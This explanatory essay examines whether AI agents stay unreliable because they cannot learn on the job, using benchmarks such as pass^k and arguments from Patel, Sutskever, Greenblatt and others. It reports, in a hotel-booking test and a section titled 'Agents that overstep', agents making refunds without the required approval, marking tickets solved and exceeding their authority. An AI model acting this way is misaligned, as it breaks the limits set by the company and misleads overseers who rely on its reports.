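# Whether AI agents stay unreliable because they cannot learn on the job

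## What an agent keeps from one task to the next, and how its reliability is measured

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model reads a request, chooses an action such as a database query, reads the result, and then chooses the next action, until it finishes the task or gives up. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and run office procedures. Agents now do much of this work well but keep failing at some of it. One explanation is that they do not learn on the job. An employee who mishandles a case in the first week will probably handle it properly in the tenth, while an agent may repeat the mistake indefinitely. The failures might instead come from random slips, weak reasoning or poor surrounding software, which experience might do little to fix. To choose between these explanations, we need some idea of what an agent carries over from one task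 to the next and what it means to call an agent reliable.

### What survives the end of a task

An agent's language model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers normally stop changing the weights once they release a model, which is then called "frozen". Everything specific to a task reaches the model through its context, the text it takes as input at each step, including instructions, the customer's messages and the results of earlier actions. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that assembles the context, runs the actions and stores files. When a task ends, the weights are unchanged and the harness normally discards the context, so only what the harness has saved remains for later tasks.

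*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on customer service at a simulated bank, with a second language model playing the customer. It has 97 tasks and a knowledge base of 698 documents, on topics from savings rates to the internal procedure for replacing a card. The average task draws on almost 19 documents and takes nine or ten actions. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and the customer's transaction history require the agent to cancel it. In another, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, so the order matters, but many agents took the requests in the order the customer mentioned them.

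Suppose an agent meets this last customer on its first day. It files the dispute, applies for the higher limit, and gets a rejection. The rejection is now in its context and it can search for the policy, so it may well work out what went wrong and explain it to the customer. This is in-context learning, which means adapting to the current input without changing the weights. When the conversation ends, the dispute and the failed application stay in the bank's records, but in the simplest kind of harness nothing records the general rule. If another customer asks for the same two things on the hundredth day, the agent starts with the same weights and the same 698 documents, and is about as likely to get the order wrong.

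A new employee could easily make the same mistake on day one, but a supervisor or an angry customer would then explain the rule, and the employee would remember it. By the hundredth day, the employee would also have a sense of which documents matter and which customer claims need checking, some of it not written in any manual. This description is somewhat idealized, because people forget things and never hear about many of their mistakes, but it is the standard people have in mind when they complain that agents do not learn on the job.

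### Three places where learning can happen

The CLE Team, the group behind a benchmark of professional work spread over linked assignments, put all the possibilities into one update rule. As the CLE Team (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, set it out, with the letters changed here for ease of reading:

$$(W_{n+1}, M_{n+1}) = U(W_n, M_n, E_n)$$

W stands for the weights and M for stored state, meaning whatever the agent retains outside the weights. E is the experience available for learning: records of actions and their results, along with any corrections or scores. U is the procedure that turns all this into new weights and new stored state. It might be a training run, or a routine that writes a note after each task. With a frozen model the rule shrinks to

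$$U(W_n, M_n, E_n) = (W_n, M_{n+1})$$

so that only the stored state can change. The bank agent with the simplest harness is a more extreme case, in which M does not change either and experience leaves no trace at all.

The context is the first and quickest place where an agent can learn. Research in 2020 showed that a large language model can pick up a new task from a few demonstrations in its input, but it retains what it learns this way only while the text stays there. Developers can also use the context as stored state by keeping the history of earlier tasks in it, until that history exceeds the maximum input the model accepts.

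External memory, the M of the rule, holds notes, rules or past cases in files or a database. The bank agent might save a line such as "no limit increase while a dispute is pending". That line helps on day one hundred only if somebody or something wrote it correctly, the harness or the agent finds it at the right moment and puts it into the context, and the model acts on it. The CLE Team says that two commercial agent systems, Claude Cowork and Codex, already have built-in procedures for keeping memories and reusable skills. The bank agent without external memory is therefore a baseline, and many agents in use have some memory of this kind.

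A change to the weights affects the model's behaviour on every later task, so it needs no retrieval step. This is also a danger, because training a network on new material can badly degrade abilities it had before. Researchers described this effect, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, list it among the reasons why organisations rarely update weights in deployment, along with the cost of training infrastructure and the need to repeat evaluation and safety checks after every update. They write that, as a result, an agent usually ends its time in service no more able than when it started. All three work for a company that makes a memory system for agents, so they have a commercial interest in this claim, but it is necessarily true of an agent with frozen weights and no stored lessons.

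### Reliability as distinct from average success

The usual score for an agent is its average success rate over a set of tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader notion of reliability, borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering. It has four parts: consistency (whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task), robustness (whether it copes with rephrased requests and faulty tools), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results), and safety (how much damage its failures do). The average success rate measures none of these. For example, an agent that always fails the same tenth of its tasks gets the same score as one that fails a random tenth each time.

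Consistency bears most directly on learning, and it has a simple measure. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the customer-service benchmark on which the simulated bank builds, introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over tasks. The paper contrasts it with the older pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits programming problems where a test can pick out a correct answer, but an agent answering a bank's phone gets one attempt per caller and must succeed again when the next caller has the same problem.

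If an agent has a chance p of success at a task, its pass^k on that task is p multiplied by itself k times. Take an agent with a 90% chance on every task. Its pass^4 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, so on roughly one task in three at least one of the four attempts goes wrong. Its pass^20 is only 12%. Its pass@4, meanwhile, is 99.99%. In real tests nobody knows p, so Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from n attempts of which c succeeded, as the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no failure:

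$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A second agent might always succeed at nine tasks in ten and always fail at the tenth. Its average and its pass^4 would both be 90%. For a given average, pass^k is lowest when every task has the same chance of success, as with the first agent, and highest when each task is either certain to succeed or certain to fail, as with the second. The gap between the average and pass^k therefore indicates what kind of failures an agent has. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) also stresses that an average conceals this.

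Real agents fall in between. The highest pass^4 that Shi and colleagues recorded in the simulated bank was 13.4%, by GPT-5.2 (an OpenAI model that has since had several successors) using one of the search methods. With that method, it succeeded in 24.7% of single attempts. If every task had carried the same 24.7% chance of success, pass^4 would have been about 0.4%, so its successes were heavily concentrated on certain tasks that it could do repeatedly. GPT-5.2's results were more mixed on Thinkingbox, Microsoft's benchmark of 507 business tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports that in 20 attempts at each task, the model solved 44 tasks every time and 77 never. It solved the other 386, about three quarters of the total, on some attempts but not others.

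Stronger models narrow the gap but don't close it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has the highest pass^20 on Thinkingbox, at 47.5%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranks only fifth by average success, at 58.3%, but second by pass^20, at 46.9%. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, so it can evidently do almost all of them, but it can't do them every time, and its pass^20 is 17.6%. These pass^20 figures come from a slightly more generous formula than the one above and, at least for GPT-5.2, run a few points higher than the share of tasks solved in all 20 attempts.

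### The tail, and why it decides who has to watch

The tail of an agent's reliability is the set of failures that remain once it handles most tasks of a kind. At the bank, these might include customers whose transaction history triggers an obscure exception, and ordinary requests that the agent gets wrong for no visible reason. The term applies to jobs that agents already get right at least nine times in ten, so it hardly fits the results from the simulated bank, where agents failed more often than they succeeded.

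If a bank's agent handles 1,000 requests a day and gets 950 right, but nobody can tell from the outside which 50 went wrong, an employee has to check all 1,000. Raising the success rate to 97% prevents 20 failures, but the employee still has to check every request. The bank saves a lot of work only once it would rather accept the remaining failures than pay for the checking, which is why the last few per cent matter so much. That point depends on what a failure costs. A bank might leave an agent unattended at 97% if it only gives out opening hours, but keep a person watching at 99.5% if it cancels cards. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish agents whose work a human approves from agents whose output is final. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable on its own.

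Better predictability would help with some of this, because if an agent flagged its own doubtful cases, people would only need to check those. But failures can look just like successes. In *ThinkingBox*, Kundu and Milletarì (2026) describe a test in which a traveller asks to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room. Company policy requires a manager's approval before such a change. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money, marked the ticket solved and told the traveller it was done. A reviewer who read only the conversation would have seen a satisfied customer and no sign that approval was missing.

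An average can also hide how severe the failures are. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still score well on average, so Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and report it separately.

### Measuring improvement

pass^k has one awkward property for anyone interested in learning. It assumes that attempts are independent, and testers normally make sure of this by wiping everything between them, so that no agent could learn from its first attempt even if it had the means. If they leave the memory switched on, an agent that fails once, absorbs the lesson and then succeeds three times running scores zero on pass^4 for that task, the same as an agent that failed all four times. Tablan and colleagues, who ran the bank tasks with memory active, therefore also report the success rate at the first attempt,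 the second, and so on.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, approach the problem differently. They call a system stateless if its response depends only on the current problem, and stateful if it can also draw on the problems before it. They then run the same system both ways on the same problem and subtract:

gain = score with accumulated experience − score without it

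For the bank agent, this would mean giving it the hundredth day's requests twice, once with its notes and once without them. The subtraction matters because a rising score alone is weak evidence of learning, since the later requests may have been easier or the model may have been good at them all along. To make sure there was something to learn, Asawa and colleagues built sequences of problems around facts that no model could have met in training. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar product database that stores electronics prices in whole cents and other prices in dollars. Halfway through, the database's table names and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

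Asawa and colleagues shorten Continual Learning Bench to CL-BENCH, but the Chinese technology company Tencent and Fudan University have an unrelated benchmark called CL-bench. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the Tencent and Fudan benchmark tests whether a model can absorb new knowledge from material in its context, such as the laws of a fictional country, and reason with it straight away. Its 1,899 tasks don't measure whether a system improves from one task to the next, so its scores are not evidence about on-the-job learning. The discussion below uses only Continual Learning Bench.

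## The case that missing on-the-job learning is the cause

The best-known advocate of this explanation is Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) described spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce the show. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do almost any job a person can do at a computer.) He asked them to rewrite automatic transcripts so that they read well, pick out clips for social media, and draft essays with him passage by passage. These tasks are short and involve only text, so they should suit a language model, but he rated the models five out of ten.

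### Coaching a person and coaching a model

The low score bothered Patel less than having no way to raise it. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things, such as what the audience liked and what excited him, without anyone designing exercises for them. He could keep rewriting a model's standing instructions, but the model never improved nearly as much as an employee would. He concluded that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies as they practise, and less because of their raw intelligence. He kept paying a person to rewrite his transcripts, although Claude 4 Opus, then a leading Anthropic model, could technically do it.

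Patel used an analogy about teaching the saxophone to explain why instructions fall short. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing how it sounds and adjusting. Patel imagined a teacher who instead sends each child away after the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next child, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No child will ever play well, however good the notes become. Each child stands for a new session with a frozen model, and the notes stand for its instructions.

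The analogy claims that every session starts from the same place, which is true of any agent without stored state. It also claims that people can't write some skills down, so even careful notes would not help much. How far the second claim holds depends on the job. The bank's rule that a pending dispute blocks a higher credit limit fits on one line. A sense of which customers' stories need checking might not, and a feel for what makes a good podcast clip probably doesn't. Patel expected written summaries to be less brittle in software engineering, where most of the work is text.

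He also noticed that models did learn from him during a session. When he co-wrote an essay with one, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad. He would rewrite a paragraph himself, tell the model bluntly what he thought of its attempt, and then get good suggestions for the next one. By the next session, the model had lost what it had learned. Some harnesses compress a long session into a summary, but this also loses information. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an optimisation that the two of them had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it.

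These observations fit Patel's diagnosis, since the model evidently could learn his taste from a few corrections but had no way to retain it. They are one user's impressions of models from mid-2025, unsupported by measurements. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that learning is the main limit on most tasks, but in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) essay, he thought it quite plausible that it was for these ones. He also thought that some fairly simple extra training would solve Patel's problem.

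### Why developers can't train for every job in advance

If extra training would work, developers could put the missing skills into the model before release. They already do this on a large scale with reinforcement learning, trial and error that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. They pay suppliers to build practice environments where AI learns to navigate websites or write financial models in Excel.

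In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel explained why he thinks this will not be enough. At a dinner, a biologist said her recent work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel objected that this training would cover one small task, done the way this particular laboratory prepares its slides, and that the next small task would need another round. He argues that human labour is valuable because people don't need a custom training loop for each task. In his view, people do a hundred things a day that take judgment and knowledge picked up at work, and these tasks differ between people and from one day to the next.

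He also argued that if developers expected models to learn on the job soon, they would have little reason to pay for lessons in Excel now. Their spending is fairly weak evidence, because a company with customers today might pay for those lessons even if it expected much better learners in two years.

Patel accepted that it makes sense to teach common tools such as browsers once, centrally. His argument therefore covers only the part of a job that is specific to a company or a person, and it is stronger the larger that part is. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, he called the size of that part a question about jobs more than about AI research. Some work, such as that of bank tellers and travel agents, is predictable enough that older technology took much of it over, while other work brings unfamiliar problems every day. In the December essay he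 had also doubted that one occupation keeps supplying important new lessons forever. The first thousand AI consultants might learn a great deal from their clients, but the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed. If so, a developer that pooled the lessons could eventually teach most of the occupation in advance, leaving only what is specific to each client to be learned on the job.

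Patel gave a further reason in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, also from June 2026. Reinforcement learning has worked best in verifiable domains, where a computer can check the result. Operating a computer through its screen is also easy to check, since an order either goes through or doesn't, yet agents have improved at it more slowly than at coding. Likely reasons include a shortage of training data, but Patel thinks people underrate the difficulty of repeating the task. A thousand copies of a coding agent can try to add the same feature to identical copies of a program, and the developer can reset everything and run them again, but a thousand agents can't practise the same checkout on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect and block them. He calls this kind of repeatability "grindability". Developers can get round the problem by building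 copies of popular websites, and he expects fast progress once AI can build good copies cheaply.

Nobody can build a copy of a court case, an election or a new business that can be replayed with one decision changed to see what mattered, and the real outcome takes months or years. In such work the useful information appears only when somebody does the job. Patel's examples are what is happening inside an organisation, what people there use the model for, and what mistakes the model tends to make in the real world. Those mistakes matter most for reliability, because a developer can't write exercises to correct a failure it doesn't know about.

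Routine office work lies in between. Shi and colleagues built a replayable bank with simulated customers, so a developer could drill an agent on a bank's written rules. It would be much harder to simulate how next year's customers will behave, or a policy the bank has not yet adopted.

### The big world hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think that no amount of advance training can remove this obstacle. They have a commercial interest in the claim because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually, but they held this view before founding the company. Javed presented it as the "big world hypothesis" in a talk at the University of Alberta, part of Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023*. He proposed that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent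 the best way to act.

The two gave their reasoning in a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They argued that the world contains many other agents, some as complex as the learner, so no agent can model it completely and each must approximate. An agent of limited size does best with an approximation that fits its own part of the world, even if it fits other parts less well. When the agent moves or its surroundings change, the approximation stops fitting and the agent has to learn again. On this view, a frozen model suits its training data in general better than it suits the particular bank that uses it.

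The interviewers objected that developers can generate as much artificial training data as they like. Sutton answered that any program for generating data simulates a tiny world, which can't contain what a particular investor is thinking or how a robot's motors wear down. The interviewers then pointed to self-driving cars, which some companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers probably had to compare the simulator with the real world and correct it repeatedly. People are then doing the learning for the car, and he would rather let the agent do it.

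*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises Javed and Sutton's argument that larger models may never catch up with the world, because the world grows more complex along with the computing power available for training. It contrasts this with Huh and colleagues' 2024 "platonic representation hypothesis". If that hypothesis holds, training on enough varied material should lead a model towards whatever process generates reality, and an agent could then cope with new surroundings without further learning. This disagreement may matter less for office work than it seems, because even an agent with a perfect grasp of banking would have to be told that the bank it works for changed its dispute procedure on Tuesday.

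*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) puts the hypothesis in mathematical form. It treats the agent as a small computation running inside a larger one, its environment, much as a pattern can run inside Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules). The environment is then always bigger than the agent, however large the agent becomes, and in this setting any agent that stops learning is suboptimal. But the agent's objective, "interactivity", itself measures continued adaptation. In the experiments, it is how much continued learning reduces prediction error compared with stopping, so an agent that stops learning scores badly almost by definition. The result also doesn't show how large the loss would be in an actual job, where an agent could fall well short of the best possible behaviour and still cancel nearly every lost card correctly.

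### Learning from scarce experience

None of this would be a great obstacle if an agent could learn a job thoroughly from the few cases it meets there. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on data, Patel estimates that a person hears or reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). He puts the gap at close to a million-fold, though at the low end of his range it is about fifty thousand-fold. Bigger models learn somewhat more from the same data, but he calculates from published scaling laws that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth of the data.

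Models learn from far fewer examples within a context, as Patel found when writing his essays, and he describes the opposing case based on this. People often say that new employees need six months or more to become worth their cost. If a model's context could hold six months of experience, its weights might never need to change. Patel's main objection is the memory this would require. Llama 3 70B, an older Meta model he uses as a reference, stores about 320 kilobytes for every token in its context. A million tokens would take 320 gigabytes, more than double the 140 gigabytes its weights take up. He acknowledges that engineers can shrink this, but he thinks lasting skill comes from compressing experience into the weights, much as people seem to compress theirs, rather than accumulating it in the context.

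Training the weights, however, takes far more examples than one user provides. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, keeps updating the model behind its autocomplete feature using more than 400 million requests a day, and every request provides the same kind of data, on which suggested edits programmers accept. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed said that someone who wants to teach a model something specific doesn't want to fight 100,000 other people over what it learns. So on Patel's account, today's models can store a great deal in their weights but learn quickly only from their context, which can't hold much. He has hopes for training through self-distillation and "dreaming", his term for rehearsal in simulations that the model builds for itself, but little hope for written notes, which he thinks can't build up new skills.

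Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, attributes the problem to a more basic cause. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they learn in one situation to others. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are more like the first.

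He also linked learning to reliability. People can be robust and reliable at mathematics and programming, which did not exist for most of human evolution, so inherited knowledge is a poor explanation. He suspects that people have a better method of learning, and suggested that part of it is a dependable inner sense of how well they are doing. A teenager learning to drive notices immediately how badly it is going, without being told, and is ready after about ten hours. An agent without a similar sense can't learn from failures it doesn't notice, like the hotel refund that Kundu and Milletarì's test agent made without approval and then reported as a success.

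Sutskever agreed with Patel that continual learning is important. He said that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning instead. He imagines that even a superintelligent system might start work like a very able 15-year-old who still has to learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

But Sutskever's main example of unreliability doesn't fit Patel's explanation very well. A user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model apologises and introduces a second bug. When the user points this out, it apologises again and brings back the first. This all happens in one session, normally with the first bug still in the context, so a memory that lasted until the next day would not obviously help. Sutskever offered two other possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded, or developers may choose training tasks that resemble their benchmarks, so the skills don't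 carry over to real work.

### Patel's position in November 2026

Patel has since changed his mind about how soon AI will surpass people, but not about this weakness. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote on 13 November that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now believes AI will match the best humans at AI research within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects automated research to speed up progress so much that by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027, AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Progress in mathematics did much to persuade him. AI had recently taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

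Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered a reader who suspected him of not using AI in a real job. He said he had been arguing for a year and a half that the basic learning abilities that models lack "do in fact impair their productivity". He also rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, saying that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He considers current AI worse than humans at almost everything, except in areas where computers can check results, such as mathematics.

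These positions are compatible. Patel thinks AI research, like mathematics, has many checkable measures of progress, so models could automate it without first learning on the job as people do. That research could then produce systems with the general abilities that today's models lack. In December 2025 he had considered this route very implausible. He still thinks the gap exists, but he has changed his view of how and how soon it will close.

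The video editor is an imperfect example of this, though. By Patel's own figures, an hour of video takes up about a million tokens, so a model might struggle with the job because it can't take in enough footage at once, even if it remembers his preferences well.

### The argument applied to reliability

Patel writes mostly about whether AI is useful, which is a different matter from whether it is reliable. His five out of ten rates quality, and a model that produced an equally mediocre transcript every time would be perfectly consistent. To explain the reliability tail, the argument has to concern failures that come back. It might run as follows:

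1. Jobs contain local knowledge that a model's training did not supply, including facts, preferences, exceptions and a sense of which written rules matter when. (Empirical.)
2. Once an agent handles most tasks of a kind, a large share of its remaining failures happen because it lacks this knowledge. (Empirical.)
3. A frozen agent keeps making such a failure when the same situation comes up again. (Close to true by definition if the agent stores nothing between tasks, and empirical if it has a memory.)
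4. People in the same job mostly stop making it. (Empirical.)
5. Therefore the agent's tail persists, while an experienced employee's shrinks. (Conclusion.)

Almost everyone would agree that jobs require some local knowledge, but it is not always easy to tell when an agent lacks it. In the simulated bank, the documents contained the rule about disputes and credit limits, yet agents still handled the requests in the wrong order. The argument covers that failure only if local knowledge includes knowing that this rule matters when the two requests arrive together. That seems fair, because an experienced employee would know it. But a definition that broad would also cover failures caused by careless reading and weak reasoning, which are rival explanations.

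The argument depends mostly on the claim about the share of failures, which Patel, Sutskever, Sutton and Javed support with examples and general arguments rather than counts of failures by cause. Suppose again that the bank's agent gets 50 of its 1,000 daily requests wrong. If missing local knowledge causes 40 of those mistakes, an agent that learned perfectly would eventually make only ten a day. If it causes five, the agent would still make 45, and somebody would still have to check everything.

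It is less certain that agents repeat their failures when they keep notes. Patel's doubts about notes are strongest for skills like playing an instrument, and much of a bank's procedure is not like that. His evidence that people do better comes largely from working closely with his own editors, who could see what he liked. A bank clerk who never hears what happened to a disputed payment has much less to learn from.

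Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if nobody else fixes the failures. A supervisor who spots the dispute problem can add a line to the agent's instructions, a programmer can make the bank's software refuse the wrong order, and the developer can train the next model on similar cases. Any of these would remove the failure without the agent learning anything on the job.

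## The case that agents fail for other reasons, or can already learn enough

Patel's critics disagree with him in two ways. Some think agents fail mostly because they are still weak or careless, so even a perfect memory of the workplace would leave most of the failures in place. Others accept that agents need to learn on the job, but think that notes, long contexts and occasional retraining can teach them enough. If a company's agent is unreliable because it is weak, the company should probably wait for a better model, but if the agent is inexperienced, the company should build it a better memory.

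### Weak agents rather than inexperienced ones

Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Patel's 2025 essay, agreed that learning on the job is very useful and doubted that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. But he thought something else was holding agents back on many, and probably most, useful tasks. For example, agents doing software engineering without human help did worse at the time than people who had three hours for the task. He attributed this to their being bad agents, or just "generally dumb/confused".

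Three hours is too short for a person to get to know a workplace, so if an agent loses to a person over that period, a lack of months on the job is unlikely to be the main reason. The person does bring years of general programming experience, but AI developers can supply that in training, and Patel's argument is about experience of a particular workplace.

Some of the Thinkingbox results also support Greenblatt. GPT-5.2 tried each of those business tasks 20 times, and on about three quarters of them it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Each attempt at a task started from the same state, so a missing fact is unlikely to explain the failures, although an agent that doesn't know a rule may sometimes follow it by luck.

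Patel's side can reply that Greenblatt may have been right about the agents of mid-2025 but wrong about better ones. Suppose an early agent gets 200 of the bank's 1,000 daily requests wrong, 160 of them through confusion and 40 because it doesn't know the bank. A later model gets only 10 wrong through confusion but knows no more about the bank, so it still makes the other 40 mistakes. Missing local knowledge now causes four fifths of the failures, up from one fifth. Agents have become much better at software since Greenblatt wrote, so the mix of failures may well have shifted like this. The shift would be smaller if stronger models also need less local knowledge, for example because they are better at finding the relevant policy before they act.

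Greenblatt also guessed at why companies don't keep training their agents on the work those agents do. He thought something other than learning is usually the main obstacle, so developers have easier gains elsewhere. In the discussion that followed, he added that continuous training would be a practical nuisance and wouldn't improve performance much without more focused research. His explanation has the same weakness as Patel's inference from the money that developers spend on Excel lessons. Companies might avoid continuous training because it would help little or because of its costs and risks, and their behaviour doesn't show which.

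Greenblatt also doesn't think human learning is a different kind of process. His best guess is that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and then adjust. Reinforcement learning could do the same. He thinks it currently works worse for AI because models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each experience. He considers both differences of degree and expects them to shrink. When a reader asked for evidence that reinforcement learning was getting more out of each experience, he conceded that there was little public evidence. He inferred progress mainly from AI companies' strong incentive to make it.

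Greenblatt counts how fast someone learns on the job as one aspect of intelligence, so the distinction between a weak agent and a slow learner is less clear than it seems. An agent that can't tell when it has done something badly will be unreliable and will also learn little from the experience.

### Agents that overstep

Some failures come from an agent's inclinations rather than a lack of knowledge. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that took routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone intended.

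More time on the job wouldn't necessarily fix this. If an agent closes a customer's ticket by skipping a required approval and nobody complains, its experience suggests that skipping approvals works. A person might also take shortcuts after learning that nobody checks.

The actions an instruction permits depend partly on the company. "Sort out this customer's booking" might include issuing a refund at one company and not at another, and new employees often have to ask. An agent could learn these limits from feedback, but no bank would want its agent to learn them by exceeding its authority. Better training before release, or software that refuses unauthorised actions, would be safer, even where the agent could eventually learn from experience.

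### Aeroplanes and birds

Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, belongs to the other group of critics. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025), he objected to the goal of making language models more like people. He wrote that developers are trying to get from the Wright brothers' aeroplane to the Boeing 737 as fast as possible, and are no longer trying to build a bird. He thinks language model systems already reason in their own way, and he expects them to learn continually in a way that also differs from how people do it. The word "systems" matters because it covers the harness and its stored files as well as the model.

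Lambert thinks that if developers keep scaling up their systems, they will get something indistinguishable from human learning without solving continual learning separately. He called continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that researchers find irresistible whether or not anyone needs the answer. He wrote that models already picked up subtle context extremely fast and that ChatGPT's memory feature had become far better for him. He expected this to start to seem magical with the models of the following 18 months, which end in February 2027. He also cited the AI researcher François Chollet, who had asked Patel how adapting to a new task differs from learning on the fly, since the two sounded like the same thing.

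Patel's side can easily reply to Chollet that learning has to last. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes current AI as having two superhuman memories, one in the weights and one in the context, with no pathway between them.

The aeroplane comparison is harder to answer. It seems right that an agent needn't learn by the same mechanism as a person. A 737 doesn't learn from its own flights, yet airliners became extremely safe because investigators studied crashes and engineers changed the design of the whole fleet. Developers could do the same with agents. But all 737s fly through much the same air, whereas a dispute procedure that is right at one bank may be wrong at another, so changing every copy of a model can't fix a failure that depends on where the copy works. The comparison also doesn't show whether current systems learn well enough by their own methods. To find out,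 we would have to check whether they stop repeating their mistakes.

Lambert has also been less confident about scaling in his newsletter, Interconnects, than in his reply to Patel. *What comes next with reinforcement learning* connects continual learning with reinforcement learning on very long tasks. It predicts that developers will keep scaling up reinforcement learning, but says it is very unclear whether the new training problems will teach models anything notably different.

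His priorities don't seem to have changed much since. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026), Lambert listed six research questions that he considers vastly underexplored. The first is the design of harnesses, including how they manage a model's context, and continual learning isn't on the list. The researcher Andrew Lampinen is somewhat impatient with the continual learning field too. In his May 2026 essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, he says he thinks it focused on what turned out to be the wrong problems. But he still considers people better than AI at continual learning, and thinks the remaining problems are very important.

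### Notes, examples and small adapters

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a more practical case in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), proposing fixes for most of Patel's complaints. He suggested collecting good examples of the writing style that Patel's model forgot between sessions and putting them into the context at the start. He also suggested using a code comment, as human programmers do, to explain the optimisation that Claude Code undid, so that the agent would see the reason before changing anything. He admitted that he didn't know whether this worked yet.

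Mowshowitz also doubted the saxophone analogy. In it, Patel's teacher can only pass a page of notes to a new student. A user can give a model hundreds of thousands of tokens at once, let it look up far more, divide the work among several copies with different instructions, and have it write tools for the parts it does badly. The user can also restart the model from the same state as often as necessary, which no music teacher can do with a student. Mowshowitz was confident that with enough work he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone essentially perfectly, which would put the skill in ordinary software instead of the model.

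For taste and preferences, he proposed memory features, LoRA adapters and occasional training of the whole system. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds a small set of trainable weights to a model, so a company can adjust the model's behaviour without changing the original weights. Mowshowitz acknowledged that such methods don't allow radical changes. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article, compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook. A few notes can modify the recipes, but they can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

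Mowshowitz argues that companies put far less effort into teaching models than into training people. American doctors need a degree, four years of medical school and then years of residency, and many ordinary employees don't earn back their cost for years. Patel spent only a hundred hours with language models. Mowshowitz thinks a company would get very different results if it spent as much on preparing a model for one particular job as it does on training a person, and gave the model its own tools and a rule to pass anything unfamiliar to a supervisor. Few companies try, because a better general model will probably arrive before the investment pays off. If he is right, agents do poorly at specific jobs partly because no one has taught them much.

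The rule about supervisors could make an agent reliable without making it more capable, but only if the agent can recognise the requests it will get wrong. Greenblatt thinks one of the main things models do worse than people is judge their own work.

Patel's side could also object that in most of these fixes a person does the learning. Someone has to notice that the agent keeps undoing the optimisation, work out why, and write the comment, or choose the examples of good style. That works for a handful of recurring mistakes, but an agent may also make hundreds of rare ones, and a company that has to find and diagnose each of them doesn't save much supervision. An agent that could write useful comments and choose good examples itself would avoid this objection.

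More frequent training might reduce the human effort. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, replied to Patel that he expects a gradual transition in which developers add a round of training every week, and eventually every day, with a growing share of data from real work. He described the early versions as "janky" and said he expects more elegant methods to replace them. This would count as on-the-job learning in the sense that matters for reliability, even though no agent would learn by itself between rounds.

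### Six months in a context window

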